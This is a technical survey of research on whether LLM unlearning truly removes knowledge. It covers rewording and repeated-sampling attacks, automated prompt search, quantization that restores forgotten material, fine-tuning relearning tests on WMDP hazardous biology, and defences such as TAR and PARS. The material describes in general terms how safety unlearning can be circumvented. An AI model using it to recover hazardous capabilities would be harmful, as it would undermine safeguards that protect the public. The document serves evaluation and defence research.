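The most damaging test was a trivia quiz of 1,239 questions. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original when the models had to write short answers, and only a little worse when they had to choose between two answers. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score suited the unlearning method too well. The method trained the model to avoid words like "Hogwarts", and the score counts such words, but a model can answer "A" or "B" without using any of them.

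Still, when the researchers told the original model to behave as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, its familiarity fell less than it did after the unlearning training.

### Rewording the question

When a method trains on one wording of a question, its effect may carry over only partly to other wordings, because they produce somewhat different activations. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and an older method, LLMU, with simple prompting strategies and reported that accuracy on unlearning benchmarks rose by up to 1,750%.

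The 1,750% rise means the final accuracy was 18.5 times the starting accuracy, so the model can't have started above about 5.4%. If the test used four-option questions, that is far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model must then have been failing to give usable answers, and part of the rise may have come from getting it to answer in the right format.

In 2025 work cited in *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), translations and paraphrases brought back a large fraction of suppressed facts. Researchers have also begun to test whole conversations. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests gradient ascent, NPO and RMU this way on WMDP's biology and computer security questions.

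### Asking the same question many times

If a secret appears in 5% of a model's answers, someone who collects 50 independent answers has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing it at least once. At a rate of 1%, the chance is still about 39%.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a measurement:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each S is a score between 0 and 1 for how much one answer reveals, and E is the average over the model's random choices. If the score can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of k answers reveals the secret. The researchers generated 200 answers to each question and used them to estimate leak@k for values of k up to 128.

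The table shows the results for a model with about a billion parameters on TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors. An answer counts as a leak if a reader would infer the correct answer from it.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
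| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

With 128 attempts, a model can guess many of the answers. NPO's score rose from 0.206 to 0.745, but the score of the retrained model, whose training data never included these authors, also rose, to 0.622. NPO's rise is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. In another of their tests, one of the retrained model's 64 answers correctly gave 669 as the number that will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland.

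The difference from the retrained model is therefore more informative than the leak itself. NPO had closed about 69% of the gap between the original and the retrained model when measured with one answer, but only about 53% with 128 answers. Repeated sampling revealed knowledge that a single answer missed, but much less than one would conclude from the raw figures. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, leaked less than the retrained model at every point in the table.

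The comparison matters much less for a secret that is hard to guess. A model that had never trained on the woman's emails would produce her four-digit garage code in about 1.3% of sets of 128 guesses. An unlearned model that gives the code in 5% of single answers has almost certainly kept some information about it.

The simple arithmetic also assumes that every question leaks at the same rate. If each had leaked at NPO's average rate of 0.206, at least one of eight answers would have revealed the secret 84% of the time, but the measured figure was 48%. Some questions leak often and others hardly ever, so an average can hide a few facts that the model often reveals.

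Sampling settings strongly affect how much leaks. One setting, top-p, limits the choice at each step to the most probable tokens, whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage grew quickly with more answers when p was 1 but hardly grew when p was 0.2, even when the researchers made the choice among the remaining tokens more random. One unlikely token can be enough to cause a leak, because once the model has produced the start of a secret, the rest often becomes highly probable. A company that runs its own system can keep p low, but anyone who downloads the model can choose another value.

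RULE, the researchers' own method, samples answers during unlearning and adds the ones that leak to the forget set. It reduced leakage to 0.041 over 128 answers. On the strictest view, that is too low, because the retrained model's leakage was 0.622.

### Letting a program search for the question

An attacker can also learn from failed attempts. REBEL automates this with two other language models, one to rewrite the question and one to judge how much of the hidden answer the unlearned model has revealed. It keeps the most successful versions and rewrites them again, for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. On multiple-choice questions, it uses the probability of the correct option instead of a judge.

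Rybak and colleagues tested 400 questions from TOFU and 100 from WMDP's biology set, using different models for each. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the correct answer came out.

| Unlearning method | TOFU, asked plainly | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, asked plainly | WMDP, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2 | 60 | 22 | 33 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0 | 8.25 | 21 | 31 |
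| Fine-tuning to reply "I don't know" | 0.5 | 22 | 32 | 93 |

The search usually found more than repetition did. For the "I don't know" model on TOFU, 1,000 random answers raised the rate to only 3.25%, while REBEL raised it to 22%.

These results show that testing with plain questions can badly underestimate what other prompts will bring out, but they probably overstate how much knowledge remains. The model that rewrites the questions is given the hidden answer, which a real attacker wouldn't have. It might put hints in the prompt or steer the unlearned model towards the answer. The results also include no retrained model, so we can't tell how often REBEL would "recover" a fact that the model had never learned.

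This is a particular problem for multiple-choice questions. A model that knows nothing and picks one of four options at random for each wording would, with 20 wordings, choose the right option at least once on 99.7% of questions. A score of 93% after thousands of attempts therefore needs a control before anyone can call it recovered knowledge.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) applies a varied set of jailbreaks to five unlearning methods, including RMU and ELM, and reports the highest accuracy that any single jailbreak achieves. This measure is safer because luck adds much less when each jailbreak has to work across a whole test. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the best of 20 random guessers would typically score about 27%.

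### Rounding the parameters

An unlearned model's answers can also change after *quantization*, a common step that stores the model's parameters with fewer digits so that it will run on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning.

Quantization rounds each parameter, or weight, w to a multiple of a fixed step Δ:

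Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest absolute value of any weight in the group. If max|w| is 0.8, the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1 with four bits and 0.8/128 = 0.00625 with eight bits.

For example, unlearning might change a weight from 0.312 to 0.327. With four bits, both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With eight bits, they round to 0.3125 and 0.325, so most of the change remains.

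A change smaller than the rounding step can survive four-bit rounding if it crosses a rounding boundary, so Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that a change has to exceed the step. With a step of 0.1, for example, a change from 0.345 to 0.360 crosses the boundary at 0.35, and rounding enlarges it to a full step, from 0.3 to 0.4. But a change of 0.015 crosses a boundary only about 15% of the time, so rounding would remove it from about 85% of weights.

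Developers usually keep the changes from unlearning small to protect the rest of the model. They train in very small steps, and the retain term holds the model close to the original. Across the methods with a retain term, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After four-bit quantization, they had 83%, measured against the original model at the same precision. Eight-bit quantization made little difference.

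For example, MUSE, the benchmark of real texts, gives a model a higher score the more closely its continuations of passages from the Harry Potter books match the originals.

| Model | Full precision | Four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
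| NPO, kept close to the original on the retain set | 12.4 | 70.9 |

At full precision, the last two models in the table score close to the retrained model. Rounding barely changes the retrained model's score but brings the other two models' scores most of the way back to the original model's. Rounding adds no information about the books, so these two models must have kept it.

Gradient ascent alone seems to pass, but only because it ruined the model, which also scored zero on the retain set. This fits the explanation, since gradient ascent probably made changes too large for rounding to remove.

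The effect is stronger for some unlearning methods than others. On a benchmark about 200 famous people, Zhang and colleagues found that four-bit quantization raised a model's score on questions about forgotten people from 27.6 to 49.3 after gradient ascent, but only from 36.1 to 42.7 after NPO. They note that a study by Kolbeinsson and colleagues reached different conclusions, but object that it didn't consider whether the unlearned models remained useful.

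Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied models that had collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set. Quantization, adversarial prompts and prompts containing five examples from the forget set all failed to restore what these models had lost, but brief fine-tuning succeeded. Quantization's failure here is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because unlearning that causes a collapse has usually changed the parameters a lot. Quantization therefore can't serve as a general test, since knowledge it doesn't restore may still be recoverable in another way.

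Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the recovery by training only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set, in larger steps. For one version of gradient ascent on the books, the score stayed at about 16 after the model's weights were rounded. For another, it stayed at zero, but the model's result on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. They admit that their method is very sensitive to its settings.

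A developer can at least check for this problem by quantizing the model before releasing it. The check is worth making because someone who quantizes the model just to run it on a laptop could recover the knowledge by accident.

### When a low score only means a broken answer

A model may also score near chance because it has stopped answering properly. For example, a model that always chose "A" would score about 25% on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, no matter how much it knew.

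Reisizadeh and colleagues found a case like this in a model unlearned with NPO and tested on WMDP's biology questions. Its accuracy stayed at 26% however many answers they sampled. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When they removed the options and let it write freely, it produced gibberish. The model could no longer respond sensibly to the questions, though its 26% score had looked like the result of ordinary gaps in knowledge.

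The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can choose the wrong letter and then reveal the hazardous fact while explaining its choice. In a later paper (also called *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, but not the one with the Mount Fuji example), four of the same researchers point out that a method can make a model fail every multiple-choice question just by disturbing the ranking of a few tokens at one position. The model might still be able to write out the answer.

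*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) therefore recommends asking open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones, both about the forgotten subject and about everything else. It argues that multiple choice can't fully show how much NPO damages general ability, or how well a method that trains the model to refuse has worked.

Benchmarks also tend to test forgotten and retained subjects separately. Thaker and colleagues showed that small changes in how a benchmark combines the two can expose failures. For example, a single prompt might ask where a forgotten author and a retained author were born. A model that has learned to refuse whenever the forgotten author's name appears may refuse the whole question, losing an answer it should have kept. Another model may give the permitted answer and then the forbidden one too. Neither failure would appear if the evaluator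 asked about each author separately.

### What a developer can claim after a pass

A developer whose model passes these tests has good evidence that ordinary users won't come across the forgotten material, provided the tests used realistic sampling and the model still answers other questions well. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, similarly judge suppression sufficient against casual questioning but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works. A company that runs its own system can make such a search harder by limiting how often each user can query it.

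Passing a question-based test doesn't justify any claim about a model's weights. Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, even though better questions would have had little chance of revealing that it retained anything.

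## If brief retraining brings the knowledge back, was it ever gone?

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. Lee and colleagues could interpret the return of Korean because they had a reference model that had never trained on the language. Most relearning experiments have no such reference, so they show only that a model answered some questions incorrectly after unlearning and correctly after a little more training, which could happen in three ways.

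When brief fine-tuning restores knowledge, unlearning may have changed only how the model responds to the subject and left the facts in its parameters. Another possibility is that the knowledge was gone and the fine-tuning text taught it again. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on the email with the garage code will get the code back whether or not the model had forgotten it. The knowledge may also have been gone but quick to learn because the model kept related skills. A model that knows plenty of general biology may need only a few papers to become good at specialist virology. Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score without adding any biology by giving it practice with the test format, such as answering with a single letter.

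Unlearning has failed only if the knowledge was still in the model but hidden. Quick relearning doesn't prove that it was, because a model that never knew the subject will also learn it quickly if it has the right background.

### Telling hidden knowledge from new learning

An evaluator can rule out reteaching by fine-tuning on one set of facts and testing on another, provided the first set neither contains nor implies the answers to the second. The woman's other emails don't mention her garage code, so if fine-tuning on them makes the model produce it, the code was already in the model. Fine-tuning could also improve test results through related skills and practice, so the evaluator gives the same fine-tuning to a similarly trained model that never learned the tested facts. Skills and practice should help both models about equally, but only the unlearned model can have hidden knowledge of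 those facts.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of four-option questions before unlearning and 30% afterwards. The evaluator fine-tunes it on independent facts and its score rises to 70%, so it seems to have recovered 40 of the 50 points it lost. The same fine-tuning raises the score of a never-taught model from 30% to 35%. Skills and practice are therefore worth about 5 points, and the other 35 were probably hidden. As a formula,

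hidden share = [(U_after − U_before) − (N_after − N_before)] / (O − U_before)

O, U and N are the scores of the original, unlearned and never-taught models, and "before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning. In the example, the hidden share is (40 − 5)/50, or 70%. Without the control, the evaluator would have estimated it at 80%.

The estimate depends on the control having the right background, because a never-taught model that also lacks general biology will gain too little from the fine-tuning, and the evaluator will count ordinary skill as hidden knowledge. The other 15 points aren't necessarily gone, since longer or better-chosen fine-tuning might have recovered some of them. For a secret that nobody can guess, such as the garage code, the evaluator hardly needs a control, because practice wouldn't help a never-taught model produce it.

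Controls can greatly change the conclusion of a relearning test. *UNO* (2025) reports such tests on image generators small enough to retrain without the forgotten images. After 50 training steps in a test with 20 examples, four unlearned models of celebrity faces had gone back to producing the forgotten kind of image. The change was 33% to 53% larger than in the retrained model, so between two-thirds and three-quarters of the apparent recovery also occurred in a model with nothing to recover. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced fewer of the forgotten images than the retrained model did. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

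### Fine-tuning on text that leaves the answer out

In an early relearning test, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on the first three books of the series. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) object that those books directly answer some of the test questions. They instead fine-tuned models on related text that omits the answers.

Hu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Phi-1.5, using 200 questions and answers about ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then chose one book by each author and fine-tuned the model only on material that never names that book. One author had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on questions that mention only the first book, it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. A model that had never learned the title would have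 almost no chance of inventing it, so neither reteaching nor related skills can plausibly explain the answer.

In another experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, applied Eldan and Russinovich's method to unlearn the material, and then fine-tuned the model on passages that contain neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before this fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it.

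On both tasks, the missing name came back more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Recovery became harder as unlearning moved the model further from the original. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning may first undo the suppression and then start to overwrite the model with the new text, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

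Hu and colleagues also made a model memorize passages from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned them, and then fine-tuned it on general facts GPT-4 had written about the main characters. The model could then complete some of the memorized text word for word, which it couldn't have learned from those general facts.

Their experiment on WMDP is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B on general paragraphs based on public articles, checked that none directly answered a test question, and had GPT-4 grade the models' written answers to 70 questions. In one example, the grade fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after fine-tuning. But the unlearned model's answer was mostly gibberish, and the grade measured how relevant the answer was to the question. Fine-tuning on any fluent biology text might have raised the grade by restoring the model's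 ability to write sentences, so the recovery doesn't establish how many hazardous facts the unlearned model still had.

### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a definition of removal. Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the model's parameters after training, and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

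I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, someone who examined every parameter of the unlearned model could tell 1948 from 1949 no better than chance. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, randomly split the facts into T and V, fine-tune the model on T, and test it on V. They call this *retraining on T*, or RTT.

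Deeb and Roger applied it mainly to Llama 3 8B, using four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed, and the birth years of people with randomly generated names. For each set, T had 628 questions and V had 157. They fine-tuned on T for up to six passes, at six learning rates, and kept the best result. Their unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on random wrong answers.

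The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after RTT divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method, provided unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained facts by no more than 5%.

Because the recovery rate includes correct guesses, it makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it was. If the original model scores 75% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 66% after retraining. It has regained 41 of the 50 points above chance, or 82%, which is still most of what the original model knew.

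The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model learned through fine-tuning before unlearning them. Recovery rates were below 35% for gradient ascent and training on wrong answers, but RTT recovered most of the birthdays after RMU. Deeb and Roger also ran RTT on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy peaked at 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, so gradient ascent and training on wrong answers left little that RTT could find.

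Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned by fine-tuning are more superficial than facts learned in pretraining, and so easier to remove. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. But if they are right, benchmarks like TOFU that teach a model invented facts before unlearning them make methods look more robust than they would be on knowledge from pretraining.

They also checked that RTT can recover knowledge that is certainly still there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, even though the first half couldn't have lost anything. RTT brought it back to 83%, about the same as the 82% the model scored on birthdays it was supposed to keep.

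The experiments on pretrained facts had no never-taught control, because nobody has a version of Llama 3 trained without the major events of the twentieth century. The conclusion for pretrained facts depends on the facts being independent of one another. That assumption seems safe for the years of unrelated events but less safe for WMDP, so the researchers removed WMDP questions that draw on the same information. The approach also can't test whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming, because fine-tuning on almost any programming exercise would help with the others.

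### Is unlearning more durable than refusal?

Developers turned to unlearning partly because users can get around refusal training. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning is harder to undo than refusal training. They compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model to refuse, on the same hazardous subjects. All three models came from Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The researchers took the most probable of the four options as each model's answer, so a refusal couldn't hide what the model knew.

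They then fine-tuned each model on a few examples and measured its accuracy again.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 10 retain-set examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Refusal training was harder to undo than RMU but easier than NPO. The NPO model was also more damaged than the RMU model, scoring 52.1% on MMLU compared with 57.1%. After retraining on 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models fully recovered the hazardous knowledge. So on this evidence, we can't tell much about how long a method's effect will last from whether it is called "unlearning".

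Ten examples from the retain set can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so the retraining can't have retaught them. Łucki and colleagues had no never-taught version of Zephyr-7B to test whether related skills explained the recovery, but the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained in 2025 are a reasonable substitute. Those models had general biology knowledge, yet they still hadn't caught up after 10,000 steps of training on the hazardous papers. If a background in biology were enough to answer the questions after training on ten harmless examples, the filtered models should have caught up almost immediately.

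A vaccine laboratory might download an unlearned model and fine-tune it on a thousand ordinary biology papers. Going by these results, that could restore the hazardous knowledge without anyone intending it.

### Using fine-tuning to estimate what prompts could do

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that a company should run relearning tests even if it never releases its model's parameters and users can't fine-tune the model. Its testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the worst answer they find is only a lower limit on what users might get. If fine-tuning usually brings out at least as much as any prompt, it gives a more cautious estimate of the worst that users could get.

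To check this, Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn hazardous biology with eight methods, saved eight stages of each, and added one model that other researchers had released. They attacked all 65 models with five ways of searching for prompts and six ways of tampering with the model's activations or parameters. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table shows the best version from each of six rows of their comparison, with its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and a score out of 10 for the quality of its longer answers.

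| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Prompting alone recovered almost no knowledge from the model trained with representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, but tampering raised its accuracy by 40 points. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Some of the fine-tuning used papers from the forget set, but one step is unlikely to have taught a model that much virology.

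On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried private prompt attacks that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. Fine-tuning is therefore a good guide to how much knowledge prompts could recover, but it isn't a guaranteed limit, since the Institute's prompts recovered more from the other five. All the models came from the same original, so the pattern could be weaker in models built from a different one.

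### The objection that the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that researchers have been too quick to call unlearning shallow. They object that in many tests, researchers add information to the model and then count it as information the model had kept.

Their best evidence comes from a control model that had never been taught the facts. They took Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented, and fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. In a relearning test on these questions, that gain would look like recovered knowledge, even though the model had none to recover.

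It isn't clear what Phi-1.5 learned. Feng and colleagues blame accidental patterns in TOFU that connect one author's answers with another's. The model may also have become better at multiple choice. And each author has ten questions, so unless the researchers held out whole authors, training questions could have given clues to test questions about the same author. Whatever the cause, researchers need to measure this gain and subtract it from the recovery. The rest of the recovery may still be real. Practice at multiple choice can't explain how Hu and colleagues' model produced the title *Le Petit Sultan*.

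The way researchers score answers matters too. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on WMDP's retain set and scored the same questions in two ways. One compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. The other compares the average log-probability of the full text of each answer:

answer = the a that maximises (1/|a|) · log P(a | q)

Here q is the question, without the list of options, and |a| is the number of tokens in answer a. The models tended to return to the original's accuracy when scored by the letter method but not when scored by the text method, especially after NPO. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when they were in the same format as the data used for unlearning. A high score after fine-tuning may therefore show only that the model can again pick the right letter, which is easier than writing out the answer and of little use to an attacker who wants an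 explanation.

They make a related argument about prompts. Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to find a 100-token string that raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55% when placed before any question. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle the string could have contained the answers.

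But a string with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The search had used only six questions, and it had no obvious way to put the answers to the other thousand or more into the string. To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the test answers, used it and seven questions to search for a string, and then gave the string to the original model, which hadn't had that training. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the original model could equally have contained more of the knowledge than its first score suggested, with the string helping it respond. Giving the same string to a model that had never learned the subject would help distinguish between these explanations.

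Their article also attributes one of Łucki and colleagues' results to five retain-set examples, but the original table lists five forget-set examples. Forget-set examples are more likely to reteach the removed knowledge, but the difference matters little here because ten retain-set examples had almost the same effect on RMU.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers set and report a limit on how much information a test may add, and score answers in several formats. Both would help, though counting bits only roughly measures how much a model learns from a text. Where researchers can build a control model that was never taught the knowledge, they can measure this directly.

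### When a model resists because it is broken

If brief fine-tuning brings nothing back, the knowledge may be gone. But a model that can no longer write a sentence may also fail the questions before and after fine-tuning, even if the knowledge is still in its parameters. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that those whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little.

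In their study of reversibility, Xu and colleagues therefore test whether each unlearned model has also lost knowledge it was supposed to keep, and whether brief fine-tuning restores what it was supposed to forget. Many models had lost only the target knowledge and regained it easily. Others had collapsed but still recovered fully, and some had collapsed permanently. Developers want a model that permanently loses only the target knowledge, and Xu and colleagues report one case that seems to fit.

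Some of their tests can't distinguish hidden knowledge from reteaching. After a single unlearning request, they fine-tuned Yi-6B on the entire forget set. One version of gradient ascent had lowered accuracy on that set from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, and fine-tuning raised it to about 77%. A model that had forgotten the texts might also improve after training on them. Their comparison of data sources is more useful because it includes unrelated data, which can't have retaught the knowledge. With the same amount of text, the forget set restored the knowledge fastest, but retained data and even unrelated data also restored some of it.

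Damaging a model's general abilities doesn't always stop it from recovering forgotten knowledge. In Che and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent left a model that wrote almost as badly as the one protected by TAR, yet tampering raised its accuracy by 42 points, compared with 8 for TAR. Deeb and Roger similarly applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained facts fell to 25%, and the model still recovered most of the forgotten years. TAR's resistance must therefore come from something besides poor writing, although the model it protects writes too badly to be useful.

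A relearning test can also miss hidden knowledge in a model that works well. RTT relies on the unlearning method hiding all the facts in much the same way, so that uncovering those in T also uncovers those in V. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on T might not uncover the facts in V. Recovering facts in a test with good controls is strong evidence that they were hidden, but failing to recover them is much weaker evidence that they were removed.

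### Defences trained to resist relearning

Several recent methods try to make unlearning survive fine-tuning. One approach borrows *sharpness-aware minimization*, or SAM, a general technique for finding parameters whose good performance survives small changes. Applied to unlearning, it looks for parameters θ that minimise

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + ε)

L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, ε is a change to the parameters, and ρ is the largest change considered. At every training step, the developer estimates which small change would restore the most knowledge, then trains the model to withstand it. This gives no protection against changes larger than ρ, and an attacker can usually move the parameters further by fine-tuning for longer.

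TAR, short for tamper attack resistance, goes further by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training. In Che and colleagues' tests, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's WMDP accuracy by more than ten points. But Deeb and Roger report that TAR's developers showed it is vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's representations of harmful text. When they tried many learning rates and lengths of training, the protected model became as accurate on held-out questions as the original did after the same fine-tuning. A defence may therefore pass a test only because the tester chose the wrong learning rate.

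The results from 2026 are better, but the tests are short. In September, Reisizadeh, Ruan, Liu and Hong described a method called PARS in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They unlearned MUSE's news articles with several methods, then fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Every method they compared with PARS, including SAM, showed a striking recovery of forgotten material. PARS reproduced 61% less of the forgotten text word for word than SAM did, but scored only 19% lower on questions about the articles' content, so it was much better at preventing recovery of the wording than of the facts. Fine-tuning on part of the forget set may also have retaught some of what the test measured, which would make all the methods look worse than they are.

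Researchers often compare defences by how many points a model regains, but this number depends on where the model started. If fine-tuning takes one model from 30% to 50% and another from 45% to 55%, the second regains fewer points but has more knowledge both before and after. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also from 2026, addresses this by saving models after each pass through the training data, pairing those with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts, and applying RTT to each. The models trained with the paper's own method, which concentrates on directions in which activations normally vary little, consistently scored lower on held-out facts after the attack. Because RTT tests facts outside the fine-tuning data, reteaching is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

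Neither a 75-step test nor a comparison at equal starting points shows how long a defence will last. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives more direct evidence on its own method, JensUn. The researchers unlearned facts on five topics, fine-tuned the model on two of them, and asked 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. That is impressive resistance, since many earlier methods gave way within 16 steps. But recovery rose from 5% to 15% as the attack went on, and 60 questions are too few to show whether it was levelling off by the end.

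With enough data and training, an attacker can teach the subject to any working model, so no defence can prevent relearning indefinitely. A more sensible target is for the unlearned model to learn the subject no faster than a model that never knew it. Someone who removes hazardous biology from a model before publishing it would welcome even slower learning. On the strictest view of unlearning, though, slower learning is also a mismatch, because a model retrained without the data would have no special difficulty learning the subject.

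## What the inside of an unlearned model shows

A relearning test can show that a model kept knowledge that seemed to be gone, but not where the model stored it or how unlearning hid it. Some researchers therefore examine the model's weights and the activations they produce when the model processes a question.

They expect to find traces there because a model produces an answer in stages. Its middle layers might retrieve the woman's garage code and its last layers then output the digits. If unlearning changes only the last layers, the model can stop giving the code while the weights that retrieve it stay unchanged. Deeb and Roger deliberately built a model much like this in one of their birthday experiments.

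Researchers have several tools for finding such traces. *Vocabulary projection* shows which words a small group of weights makes more likely. A *probe* is a small model trained to read information from another model's activations. Other measures estimate how much each weight affects the loss on a text, and whether unlearning changes that effect.

### Finding a concept in the weights

Each layer of a language model contains a component called an MLP, whose output is a weighted sum:

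o = Σⱼ mⱼ · vⱼ

Each vⱼ is a fixed list of numbers stored in the weights. Its multiplier mⱼ, called its activation, depends on the input text. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 of these vectors in each of its 32 layers. To find the tokens a vector promotes, researchers multiply it by the matrix that converts the model's final hidden state into a score for every token, then look at the tokens with the highest scores. For a vector connected with Harry Potter, these might include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

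Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, called these *concept vectors* and used them to build a benchmark, ConceptVectors. They searched Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. After discarding 30% of the vectors in each layer with a simple score, they had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed one concept. They then read through the highest-rated vectors and kept 375.

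A vector can promote words about Harry Potter even if the model doesn't depend on it to answer questions about him. To test for this dependence, the researchers added random noise to one vector at a time and questioned the model about that vector's concept and five other concepts. They kept the 285 vectors for which the noise substantially changed the answers about the vector's own concept but left the other answers similar.

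They then applied existing unlearning methods to each concept. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B. Token overlap is the number of tokens on both the old and new top-200 lists, divided by the number on either list. The other columns measure how closely the wording of the model's answers matches their wording before unlearning. In every column, 1 means no change. MEMIT is a model-editing method that rewrites several layers.

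| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
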